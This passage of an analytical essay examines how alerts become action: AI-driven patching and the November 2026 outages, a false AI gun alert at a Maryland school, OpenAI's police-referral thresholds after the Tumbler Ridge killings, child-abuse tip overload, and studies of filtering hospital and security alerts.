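Torvalds sounded more hopeful in November. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes a report in The Register that he thinks the worst may be over. Another encouraging sign is that AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in BPF, a part of Linux that runs small programs inside the core of the operating system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

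The volume of work was still very large when he wrote. The merge window for Linux 7.4, the period in which the project accepts new code, had just been the busiest on record, with 19,671 changes (Slashdot, *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History*, 2026). But that count is a poor measure of AI-found flaws. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) notes that Torvalds thought AI might not be the only cause. People may have hurried to get their code in because they expected 7.4 to receive long-term support.

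Torvalds is better placed than almost anyone to judge Linux, but Linux is unusual because many companies pay engineers to work on it, so it can adapt in ways that a library with two part-time maintainers can't. Hendrix and Faler report that the number of vulnerabilities published across all software in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. They also quote Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, warning that a "vulnerability tsunami" was still a few months away.

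Published totals can't settle the disagreement, because they lag behind discovery. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that they omit flaws that people have found but not disclosed. The count could keep rising for months after discovery has slowed, as finders disclose flaws they had already found. A more useful measure would be how many serious reports each project has open and how long the oldest has waited. Linux could be catching up by that measure while smaller projects fall further behind.

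### What caused the November outages

Installing a patch can stop a system from working. On one day in July, Microsoft released fixes for a record 622 flaws, and its customers had to decide how quickly to install them. When a string of outages affected American companies and agencies between November 12 and 17, many people suspected that hurried patching had caused them. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* that US Senator Mark Warner was among those who suspected this.

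Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, collected the explanations for nine of these incidents and found that only one explicitly mentioned vulnerability patching, the one for the outage at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. The table covers the six incidents with a reported cause.

| Outage | Reported cause | Link to security patching |
|---|---|---|
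| Microsoft 365, November 12 | A hidden Windows defect, exposed by maintenance and heavy traffic | Not established |
| US flights, November 13 | New network equipment in Arkansas | None reported |
| Workday, November 13 | A backup site wrote to live databases | None reported |
| JPMorgan Chase, November 16 | A software bug | Not established |
| NSA, November 17 | Patches for the programming language PHP | Yes |
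| Apple, November 17 | An internal update | Not established |

Microsoft's outage was the largest, cutting off email in more than 70 countries for almost a day. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a defect that did no visible harm until North American use peaked while planned maintenance had reduced capacity and traffic from the company's Teams service had moved to the email servers. More than 80% of the affected servers stopped responding. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that a July update introduced the defect. The 622 security fixes also came out in July, but the update may have had another purpose.

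The evidence about the NSA is much stronger. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in a television interview that some systems had failed to come back as expected after patching. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation. The NSA's statement mentioned only a temporary loss of performance during scheduled maintenance and did not name PHP, according to EconoTimes' *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026).

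*NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) describes a three-day disruption to the agency's internal network for classified messages. Managers staggered arrivals at headquarters because logging in put the most strain on the network, though sources said intelligence work continued. The NSA had itself recommended the PHP patches in an October advisory.

AI may have played an indirect part. During the outage, Matishak wrote in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026) that nobody had established whether AI or a person had found the flaw. But Hendrix and Faler list an October 23 CNBC article whose headline links critical PHP flaws to AI.

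The NSA's outage is less clearly a result of haste. Its advisory came out in October, more than two weeks before the outage. The agency may have been patching its less exposed systems last, or it may have tested carefully and still missed something. The case is good evidence that patching can bring down an important network, but weaker evidence that slower patching would have prevented this outage.

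Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, gave a broader explanation, blaming recent banking glitches on patching systems in real time against AI-related threats (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan knows what his own bank has been doing, but not necessarily what caused the problem at JPMorgan Chase, which that bank described only as a software bug. A bank also looks better if an outage seems to result from protecting customers.

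*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a Washington Sun story in which an unnamed congressional official made a similar claim, that organizations were applying more patches at once than their systems were designed for. Clayton told lawmakers that the outages were separate and associated with "maintenance and technical changes". That description could include security patches, but it also covers other changes, such as a new router in Arkansas.

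Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, complained in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that no one had "fully explained anything". His colleague Arun Sundararajan found the officials' general account plausible, because flaw detection had improved dramatically and fixes hadn't sped up to match.

Data on outages give the theory little support so far. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about service outages, logged 6.4 million US reports in the week ending November 17, four times the usual number. But Mark Giles, research director at the company that owns it, told Gioino that the timing looked like "a bit of a coincidence". Excluding the pandemic years, outages in Downdetector's US and UK data have fallen since about 2022. The count for the 30 days to mid-November was typical because October had been quiet.

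If mass patching were already breaking many systems, outage reports on Downdetector should have risen earlier in 2026, when the number of patches was growing quickly. But Downdetector relies on complaints from the public, so it would miss some of the damage, and a failure in an internal network like the NSA's might never appear in its data.

More patches could cause more outages even if nobody became less careful. Suppose each patch independently has a 1% chance of disrupting an important system. A company that installs 10 a month has about a 10% chance of at least one disruption that month, and one that installs 50 has about a 39% chance. If hurried testing doubled the risk per patch to 2%, the second company's chance would rise to about 64%. The 1% and 2% rates are invented, but a company with good records could use its own.

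Such a company could then compare the risk of patching with the risk of waiting. Testing a patch for another week might prevent an outage, but would also leave a known flaw open. Publishing a patch can make the flaw easier to attack, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed.

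## Three cases of escalation: a school, a chatbot company and child-abuse investigators

A report of a gun outside a school forces someone to decide within minutes whether to call the police, who then have to act on what that person tells them. In October 2025, a Maryland high school principal reported an alert to a police officer after safety staff had canceled it. A few months earlier, OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had decided not to tell police about a user who later killed eight people. US officers who investigate child abuse receive more reports from online platforms than they can sort.

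### A canceled alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's public schools bought a gun-detection system from Omnilert in 2023. The system searches images from the schools' security cameras for anything that looks like a firearm. The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, reports that the three-year contract cost $2.6 million and that the state's inspector general for education counted 9,500 cameras.

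East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun* reproduces a statement by the schools and police explaining the procedure. Trained safety staff immediately review each alert and either cancel it, which requires no further action, or validate it and notify the police. Other administrators receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

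On October 20, 2025, the system sent an alert at 7:04 p.m. about a student outside Kenwood High School. Two school safety managers and a school safety facilitator from the police department looked at the image and canceled the alert by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so the officer called the local precinct. The first police officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Police drew their guns on the student, Taki Allen, who had been holding a bag of Doritos.

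The reviewers had reached the right answer in about two minutes, but it did not get through to everyone who had seen the alert. The inspector general found that 15 people received the notification, five from the school system and 10 from the police department. The principal opened the text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The investigators said that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the cancellation text. The principal noticed it only after speaking to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

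The principal acted without knowing that other recipients had already dealt with the alert, which is the opposite of each recipient leaving it to the others. It is hard to blame the principal much, because the procedure sent a warning about a possible gunman to the person responsible for the school, then relied on that person to leave the response to somebody else.

The warning also lost information as people passed it on. By the time the first officer arrived, a camera alert that three people had rejected was being treated as a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. If the precinct knew that the report came from Omnilert, it could have asked whether the safety office had validated it. Someone in the police department already knew the answer, because they had helped cancel the alert.

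School officials told the inspector general that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live. The investigators couldn't verify this because they never received attendance logs. They found that staff had held only a few meetings about the system and received no individual training. Better training might have helped, but the principal already knew to contact safety staff and tried to at some point that evening, without getting an answer.

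A principal who knew the system's record would have had good reason to wait. The system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. But the alert may have made a threat seem much more likely. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which four students allege that the software detected a gun with 90% confidence, and that Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and passed it on. No court has tested these claims. If they are true and such scores are typical, recipients could learn almost nothing from the score about how likely they were to need the police.

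People still disagree about what triggered the alert. A company spokesperson said lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position, angle and movement of the student's hand.

The inspector general also concluded that the software showed no bias, because it analyzes objects and not a person's race or gender. That argument is weak, because software can make more mistakes about one group without receiving anyone's race, for example if it handles dark skin badly in evening light. Checking for this kind of bias would require comparing false alerts across groups. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, also questioned whether the principal would have reported the alert if the students had been white. Comparing the software's errors wouldn't settle that question, because the principal decided whether to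 report the alert.

The students sued on November 17, 2026. Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* says the students want a court to bar the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The inspector general had asked the school system to reconsider how many people receive alerts, and to have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations.

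Like most case reports, this one came to light because something went wrong. The same office presumably canceled false alerts on other evenings without trouble, and no reporter wrote about them.

### A flagged account and the Tumbler Ridge killings

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company. On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old user killed two relatives at home and six people at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

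OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that, from what the company could see in June, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. A user who named a school and a date would probably have met that threshold, but one who described shootings at length without mentioning a plan might not have, however worrying the conversations were.

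The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), a strongly critical article, relays a Wall Street Journal investigation into the decision not to report the user. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, and some apparently saw signs of an imminent risk and recommended contacting Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. O'Leary's letter mentions the human review but no disagreement.

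If that account is right, the warning reached people who noticed it, understood it and wanted to respond, but had no authority to call the police. Giving every reviewer that authority would lead to more referrals of harmless users. Suppose that each of 12 reviewers would wrongly refer 5% of harmless users, independently of the others. If any one of them could call the police, a harmless user would face a 46% chance of a referral (1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46). Somebody has to settle disagreements between reviewers, and whoever did so at OpenAI made the wrong decision in this case.

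It is harder to say whether the decision was also unreasonable, because the conversations are not public. Anyone who reads them now will know what the user did eight months later, which makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were. In a fairer test, experts would read these conversations mixed with others that OpenAI reviewed in the same month, without knowing which user became a killer. If they picked out this user and few others, the company made a bad mistake, but if they also picked out hundreds of people who never hurt anyone, the decision would look more understandable.

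The ban did not work well either. The user had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the killer's name became public, even though it has a system for spotting banned users who return. Even a ban that works mainly protects the company's product from misuse and does little for the people a dangerous user might attack.

OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases, and a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to consider the risk imminent. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

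She also wrote that OpenAI had begun working with the experts "several months ago", and her letter is dated only 16 days after the killings, so some of the changes were probably made before them. If so, the company could have reviewed the accounts it had recently banned for violence under the new criteria. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review. Organizations often apply a new rule only to future cases, which is reasonable for most rules, but a person whom the old rule missed may still be dangerous.

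Even a referral might not have prevented the killings. Police would have learned of disturbing conversations eight months before the attack, but The Next Web acknowledges that nobody knows whether the police would have acted or whether Canadian law would have let them intervene. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town in April for not alerting the police.

### The cost of a lower threshold

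OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation now reaches the police. Automated tools flag it, and trained reviewers read it in context. They may dismiss it, ban the user or escalate it. A limited number of cases go on to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

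On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, a little over two a day. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the announcement gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether the new criteria increased the number. The announcement also didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI said that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that nobody outside the company can check the number of referrals.

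As evidence, OpenAI linked to two news stories. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He must therefore have been arrested in June, so the referral can't have been one of the 200 from the third quarter.

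The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the missing replies could matter a lot. They may show that a message that looks like a plan was part of a story the chatbot helped set up, or that the user ignored repeated attempts to calm him down. At Kenwood, the precinct likewise received the alarming part of the warning without the context needed to judge it.

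A company that lowers its threshold will refer more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose reviewers see 100,000 flagged accounts in a year, and 20 belong to people who will attack someone. The table compares two thresholds, using invented but plausible error rates.

| Threshold | Future attackers referred | Other people referred | Share who would attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (finds 50%, wrongly refers 0.5%) | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |
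| Loose (finds 80%, wrongly refers 3%) | 16 | 3,000 | 0.5% |

The looser threshold finds six more attackers and sends police the names of 2,500 more people who would not have attacked, or about 420 for each extra attacker. Many people would accept that to prevent a school shooting, but the police may not be able to stop all six. The effect on the other 2,500 depends heavily on how the police respond. A phone call or a visit from a mental health worker might help some of them, while armed officers at the door could do serious harm. OpenAI doesn't control which response they get in any country where people use ChatGPT.

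The looser threshold also affects people nobody refers. A company that wants to catch less explicit threats must have staff read more private conversations, including those of novelists and people grieving after a shooting. Someone with violent thoughts might stop mentioning them to a chatbot that could have suggested a helpline. Nobody has published figures on how often this happens, so it is a reason for caution more than an argument against all referrals.

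In December 2026, 21 US prosecutors sent letters asking OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to refer serious threats to police or mental health crisis teams, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). This was one of five safeguards they requested. They also wanted people to review high-risk conversations about firearms, and chatbots to refuse to help build untraceable guns. If a user combined an interest in firearms with violent or suicidal intent, they wanted the chatbot to switch to a crisis protocol that the user could not escape by calling the conversation role play.

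People had already reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account, so the demand for human review would have changed nothing there. The demand for referrals would have helped only if "serious" covered conversations without a clear plan. The prosecutors also complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI says it notifies police of imminent and credible risks, but it decides which risks qualify. The crisis-team option is one of the more useful parts of the proposal because it could make a mistaken referral less harmful.

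OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and another every six months after that. Unless these reports include the outcomes of referrals, the best-known cases will still be the ones that went wrong, like Tumbler Ridge, and the successes that the company selects. An attack that police prevented is also hard to count, because nobody can be sure that the person would have gone through with it.

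When The Next Web wrote about the case in April, Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats. Companies may start reporting more anyway. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that families of the victims sued OpenAI earlier in 2026. If a company expects to be sued for not reporting threats, but rarely for reporting them needlessly, it has a reason to report more than the police can use.

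### Tips that child-abuse investigators can't use

US law already requires online platforms that become aware of child sexual abuse material to report it to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC tries to locate the people involved, then sends the report to a police force in the US or abroad.

In 2026, US child-abuse investigators testified that many of the tips they received from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, were unusable. Meta defended its cooperation with the police. Investigators are well placed to judge how much time an unusable tip takes, but their experience doesn't establish what share of Meta's reports are unusable. A company that sends many reports will probably send more unusable ones than a company that sends few.

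The complaint fits earlier research on platforms in general. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* is based on interviews with 66 people from technology companies, law enforcement and civil society, and on three days researchers spent at NCMEC. Many interviewees called the reporting system enormously valuable, and it has led to arrests and the rescue of children. But officers were overwhelmed, and the researchers concluded that sorting the reports was a bigger problem than the number of them.

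An officer might receive two reports, each about a person who uploaded one illegal image. One might lead nowhere, and the other to someone who is currently abusing a child. The researchers found that the officer could not tell from such reports which to investigate first. The nurse in the earlier hospital example could at least rank her alerts by risk score.

Much of the missing information is fairly basic. Platforms often leave out details that would make their reports more useful, including the image or chat itself, the time of the incident, and information that helps locate the offender and the victim, such as the internet address used for the upload. Some executives don't want to assign engineers to reporting, and staff who know how to write a good report leave without writing down what they know. The process then fails at the first step from signal to action, because the platform sends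 a report that nobody could act on.

NCMEC can't easily tell platforms to do better. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that it is a government entity or agent. If it told companies what to look for, their searches could count as warrantless government searches, and courts might throw out the evidence. NCMEC therefore hesitates even to put good practice in writing, and newcomers have to learn from other companies. It also pays less than the platforms, which often hire away its technical staff. Szulanski found that a distant relationship between two units made it harder to pass on a practice, and the law helps to keep NCMEC and the platforms distant.

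### How automation and fines fill the queue

Automated reporting can create extra work for the police. Platforms commonly use hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and may send a report without any employee opening the file. This saves employees time and spares them from looking at the images. But in 2021 another federal appeals court held that police need a warrant to open a reported file unless an employee of the platform had viewed it first. Other courts disagree, so the rule varies by region.

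The same thing can happen when an AI model flags an image and sends the report without an employee looking at it. The problem may be worse than with hash matching, because a hash match means that someone has probably identified the same image before. An AI model can find new images, which are more likely to involve an unidentified child, but it will also make mistakes that an employee could have caught in a few seconds. If nobody at the company has opened the file, an officer may need a warrant to find out that it is a harmless photo, such as one of a family at the beach.

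Memes are another source of unusable tips. People sometimes share an illegal image widely out of outrage or as a misguided joke, and platforms must still report every copy. The reporting form has a box for marking such content. If nobody looks at the file and ticks the box, investigators have to open and close each case individually.

In 2024, the REPORT Act raised the maximum fine for the largest platforms from $150,000 to $850,000 for a first knowing and willful failure to report, and from $300,000 to $1 million for later failures. The law sets no comparable fine for vague reports and largely lets platforms decide how much detail to include.

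If an automated report costs a platform $1 and failing to report could bring an $850,000 fine, reporting makes financial sense whenever the chance of being fined for not reporting is greater than one in 850,000. An officer may need an hour to read the same report, but the platform doesn't pay for that hour. The platform can therefore be acting rationally, and perhaps on its lawyers' advice, when it sends tips that no investigator would have asked for.

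Extra tips can even reduce the number of useful ones that police read. Suppose an investigations unit receives 400 tips a month, of which 100 are useful, but can open only 200. If it can't tell which are useful, it will open about 50 of the useful ones. If platforms then become more cautious and send another 400 tips a month, of which 10 are useful, the unit will receive 110 useful tips among 800 but open only about 28 of them.

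It is unclear how much of this the REPORT Act has caused. The fines apply only to deliberate failures, so a platform that missed an image by accident should have little to fear from them. The Act also requires platforms to report child sex trafficking and the enticement of children, which would increase the number of reports even if the fines had stayed the same. Platforms have also been improving their detection tools throughout this period. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know how many reports came from each type of tool, and how many of those were useful to investigators.

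The Act extended the time platforms must keep reported material from 90 days to a year, as Stanford's researchers had recommended. They had found that the material had often disappeared by the time an officer asked for it. An investigator with a long backlog should now have a better chance of finding the evidence, although a child may have remained with the abuser during the delay.

Better detection could shorten the queue. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a free tool for vetted organizations that finds possible abuse images, including AI-generated ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives the company's estimate that the new tool would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing one while finding about as many abusive images. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520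 to find about the same number, raising the share of correct flags from 20% to about 38%.

The company made that estimate from its own evaluation, and results elsewhere may differ. At fal, an early partner, reviewers confirmed 72% of the tool's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. That is a good result for a difficult task, but the other 28% were something else or remained unconfirmed. A platform that forwarded all these flags to police without reviewing them would still create a lot of unnecessary work.

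A more accurate detector also wouldn't help an officer work out which of two uploaders is near a child. For that, the officer needs the report to include the uploader's location and any messages that suggest direct contact with a child, which the platform may have but leave out. Stanford's researchers urged NCMEC and police task forces to study with outside researchers how reports relate to arrests and the identification of victims. Without such figures, neither platforms nor officers can say which kinds of report most often lead police to a victim.

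## Studies of cutting, filtering and rerouting alerts

Child-abuse investigators have little say over what platforms send them, but a hospital can change many of its own alerts. It can turn some off, send some to different staff, or have a nurse or a machine screen alerts first. Researchers have studied all three changes.

### Retiring alerts

In 2020 Vanderbilt University Medical Center ran a program called Clickbusters, in which clinicians competed for gift cards and other prizes by fixing or removing bad alerts. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 419 alerts in the hospital's records system appeared a total of about 488,000 times a week, and that clinicians accepted them 1.5% of the time. Each participant chose an alert, looked up how often colleagues accepted it, reviewed the medical evidence and discussed changes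 with the departments affected.

Over two rounds of about three months each, 24 people reviewed 84 alerts. They changed 42, turned off 10 and left 32 alone. These changes cut the hospital's weekly alerts by about 71,000, or 15%. One alert about chronic care management, which a primary care doctor had identified as unnecessary, accounted for 40,813 of that reduction. The other 51 changes together removed only about 6% of the hospital's alerts.

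Most clinicians probably noticed little difference. Only about 43,000 of the 488,000 weekly alerts were pop-ups, so at least 28,000 of the 71,000 that disappeared did not interrupt anyone. Even if clinicians had accepted none of the alerts that disappeared, the share of alerts they accepted would have risen only from 1.5% to about 1.8%.

McCoy and colleagues advise hospitals to monitor quality of care after changing an alert, but their results cover only the number of alerts. They don't report whether clinicians responded better to the remaining alerts, or whether any patient was harmed because an alert had been removed.

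The program took fairly little staff time. Its leaders spent about 120 hours preparing it, and participants spent from two to more than 20 hours each. If participants averaged ten hours, the whole program took about 360 hours. If each removed alert had taken a clinician one second, the hospital would have recovered that time in about 18 weeks.

Software can help identify which alert rules to change. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* describes how AI suggested changes to Vanderbilt's alert rules, based on how clinicians had responded to alerts in 2019. The suggestions that experts approved could have removed a projected 9.3% of alerts. Vanderbilt's staff had already found some of the same improvements by hand.

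### Changing what an alert looks like or who gets it

*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 studies of medication alerts. Doctors followed the advice in 39% of cases when it came in a pop-up that interrupted them and in 62% when it came another way. The comparison covers 22 studies, only seven of which used something other than pop-ups. In four of those seven, the alerts went to pharmacists, who then advised the doctors.

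Sending alerts to pharmacists was the only change that appeared to help. Pop-ups did not clearly work better when they showed the level of danger (tiering), offered a button for the usual correction or required a reason for an override. Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists may have helped because they filter out irrelevant alerts, are more polite than a pop-up and are already consulted by doctors.

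The 22 studies counted a warning as accepted if the patient's record showed that the doctor later changed the prescription. Three studies also counted clicks on the alert itself, and found only about half as many acceptances that way. A doctor may dismiss a warning and then lower the dose anyway, so override rates based on clicks can make doctors look less responsive than they are. But checking the record can make them look more responsive than they are, because it also counts changes they would have made without the alert.

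Acceptance rates also look better when somebody has removed the weak alerts first. In *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, pharmacists reviewed 3,612 technically valid alerts and sent doctors advice about 1,070 of them. Doctors accepted the advice in 699 cases, which is 65% of the advice but only 19% of the alerts. The pharmacists' review still spared doctors about 2,500 messages, but the acceptance rate can't show how many of those mattered, and so whether the filtering was safe.

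Pharmacists can be good at screening alerts. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* cites a study in which their screening raised the positive predictive value of alerts from 20% to 71%. But a hospital that reroutes alerts to pharmacists without hiring more of them may only move the backlog to the pharmacy.

The best-known evidence for tiering alerts by severity is a comparison of two hospitals using data from 2004. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, doctors accepted all of the most severe drug interaction alerts at the hospital that tiered its alerts, and 34% at the hospital that didn't. The 100% rate may mean that the software didn't let doctors override these alerts. If so, the result shows that blocking an order works, but provides little evidence about labeling alerts by severity. Hussain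 and colleagues excluded alerts that couldn't be overridden from their review.

A small randomized trial gives better evidence that design matters. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* compared a redesigned alert about beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, with a commercial version. Clinicians dismissed the commercial alert outright about 71% of the time and the redesigned one 38% of the time. They prescribed the drug after 15 of 106 redesigned alerts and none of 59 commercial ones. Most clinicians who didn't dismiss the redesigned alert still didn't prescribe the drug.

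### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

At Kaiser Permanente Northern California, nurses review a prediction model's alerts before they reach doctors. Every hour, the model estimates each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. If the risk reaches 8%, a specially trained nurse working remotely reads the patient's chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and calls the doctor, who can start emergency treatment, arrange palliative care or both. The remote nurse then checks that the response happened.

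Kaiser's ward staff don't see the alerts. The scores appeared on clinicians' screens during a pilot at two hospitals, but Kaiser took them off the screens when it expanded the program (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020, *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*).

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) covers the other 19 hospitals, which started the program at different times between August 2016 and January 2019. It compares 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient triggered an alert with 28,462 in which a patient would have triggered one if the program had been running. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second died. After adjustment for how ill patients were and for trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78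 to 0.90). This equals about three deaths avoided per 1,000 ward patients.

The researchers also looked for harm to patients who triggered no alert, since staff might have neglected them. Their risk of death didn't rise (relative risk 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02). But they left the hospital slightly later, with a discharge rate about 2% lower, so the program may have taken a little attention away from them.

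The study randomized only the order of the first three hospitals. Escobar and colleagues found no clear change in the treatments or monitoring that patients received, and they can't rule out that a broader change in hospital culture saved the lives. They also cite a much smaller randomized trial of alerts sent to a rapid-response team, in which patients went home sooner but were no less likely to die. No one compared the remote nurses with alerts sent straight to the ward, so the nurses' contribution is unknown.

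A simpler version at a British hospital also had encouraging results. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) studied software that relayed abnormal vital signs to a rapid-response team. The team received 524 notifications, up from 405, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. This was a before-and-after comparison on two wards, so something else may have improved at the same time.

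*Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports that each hospital in Kaiser's program dedicated the equivalent of 4.2 full-time nurses to rapid response. At 40 hours a week each, that is just enough to keep one nurse on duty at all times. The 21 hospitals together needed the equivalent of about 88 full-time nurses, plus the remote team.

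These nurses had few alerts compared with the nurse in the earlier example, who had 114 a day and time for 40. The program handles about 16,000 a year, or roughly two per hospital per day, and the rapid-response nurses have no regular patients. They must act within three hours, and AHRQ reports that they do so more than 90% of the time.

Kaiser kept the number of alerts low partly by accepting a threshold at which the model catches only 49% of patients who deteriorate. Deaths still fell, which suggests that a model that misses half the cases can be useful if somebody responds properly to the rest. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that many hospitals couldn't copy the arrangement, because Kaiser spread the cost of the remote nurses across 21 sites.

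### Letting a machine filter medical alerts

A machine-learning filter costs less than a team of nurses. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, a 2025 study of a deployed system called MedGuard, reports that the system raised alerts for 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, or about 10,000. Clinicians accepted 57% of these alerts, a much higher rate than for most medication alerts. However, some acceptances only added a missing diagnosis to the record, and the study had no comparison group. The acceptance rate also does not measure mistakes among the roughly 428,000 prescriptions that the system let through.

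*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, a 2024 review, describes another system, which combined rules with machine learning and reduced a hospital's alerts from 1,613 a month to 158. It detected 81% of prescribing errors, so it missed about one in five. To judge whether that was an improvement, a hospital would need to know how many errors its staff caught when they received 1,613 alerts a month.

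The same review includes a study that trained five algorithms to predict which alerts clinicians would ignore, so that software could hide them. The filter would have hidden 14% to 54% of alerts, depending on the algorithm. This method works only if clinicians ignore the right alerts. At the teaching hospital where reviewers judged only 2.2% of kidney-alert overrides appropriate, such a filter could have learned to hide warnings that patients needed.

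To avoid this, a hospital could train the filter on alerts that experts have reviewed, but that costs more and gives the filter fewer examples to learn from. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, notes that the evidence for both tiering and machine suppression comes from single-site studies.

### AI that sorts security alerts

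Security teams have gone further and let software investigate or close alerts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes about 14 months of fieldwork at a large university's security operations center, where researchers built an AI assistant for the analysts. The assistant helps gather evidence, and the analyst decides whether to escalate. Most of the analysts were students who worked 10 to 20 hours a week and left after a year or two, taking their knowledge of the university's systems with them.

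A system called AACT takes over more of the decision. It learns from analysts' past actions to close alerts that look harmless and escalate critical ones. *CORTEX* (2025) lists it among systems reported to save a meaningful amount of work while missing few attacks. But missed attacks are hard to count in live use, because if a system closes an alert about a real attack and nobody discovers the attack, the company will record the alert as a false alarm that the system handled correctly.

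Researchers can count misses exactly in a test because they know which alerts are real. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent on 794 cases. The agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks or security problems and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. The paper estimates that experienced analysts catch 85% to 90% of real cases under time pressure, although they didn't take the same test.

About 60% of those cases were real, a far higher share than in ordinary security work. In the earlier example of a company with 1,010 alerts a day, only 10 were true. At the same error rates, the agent would pass on about 276 of those 1,010 alerts, fewer than 4% of them true. Checking them would take about six analysts instead of 21. The agent would also wrongly close about two true alerts a week, and 21 tired analysts might miss more or fewer than that.

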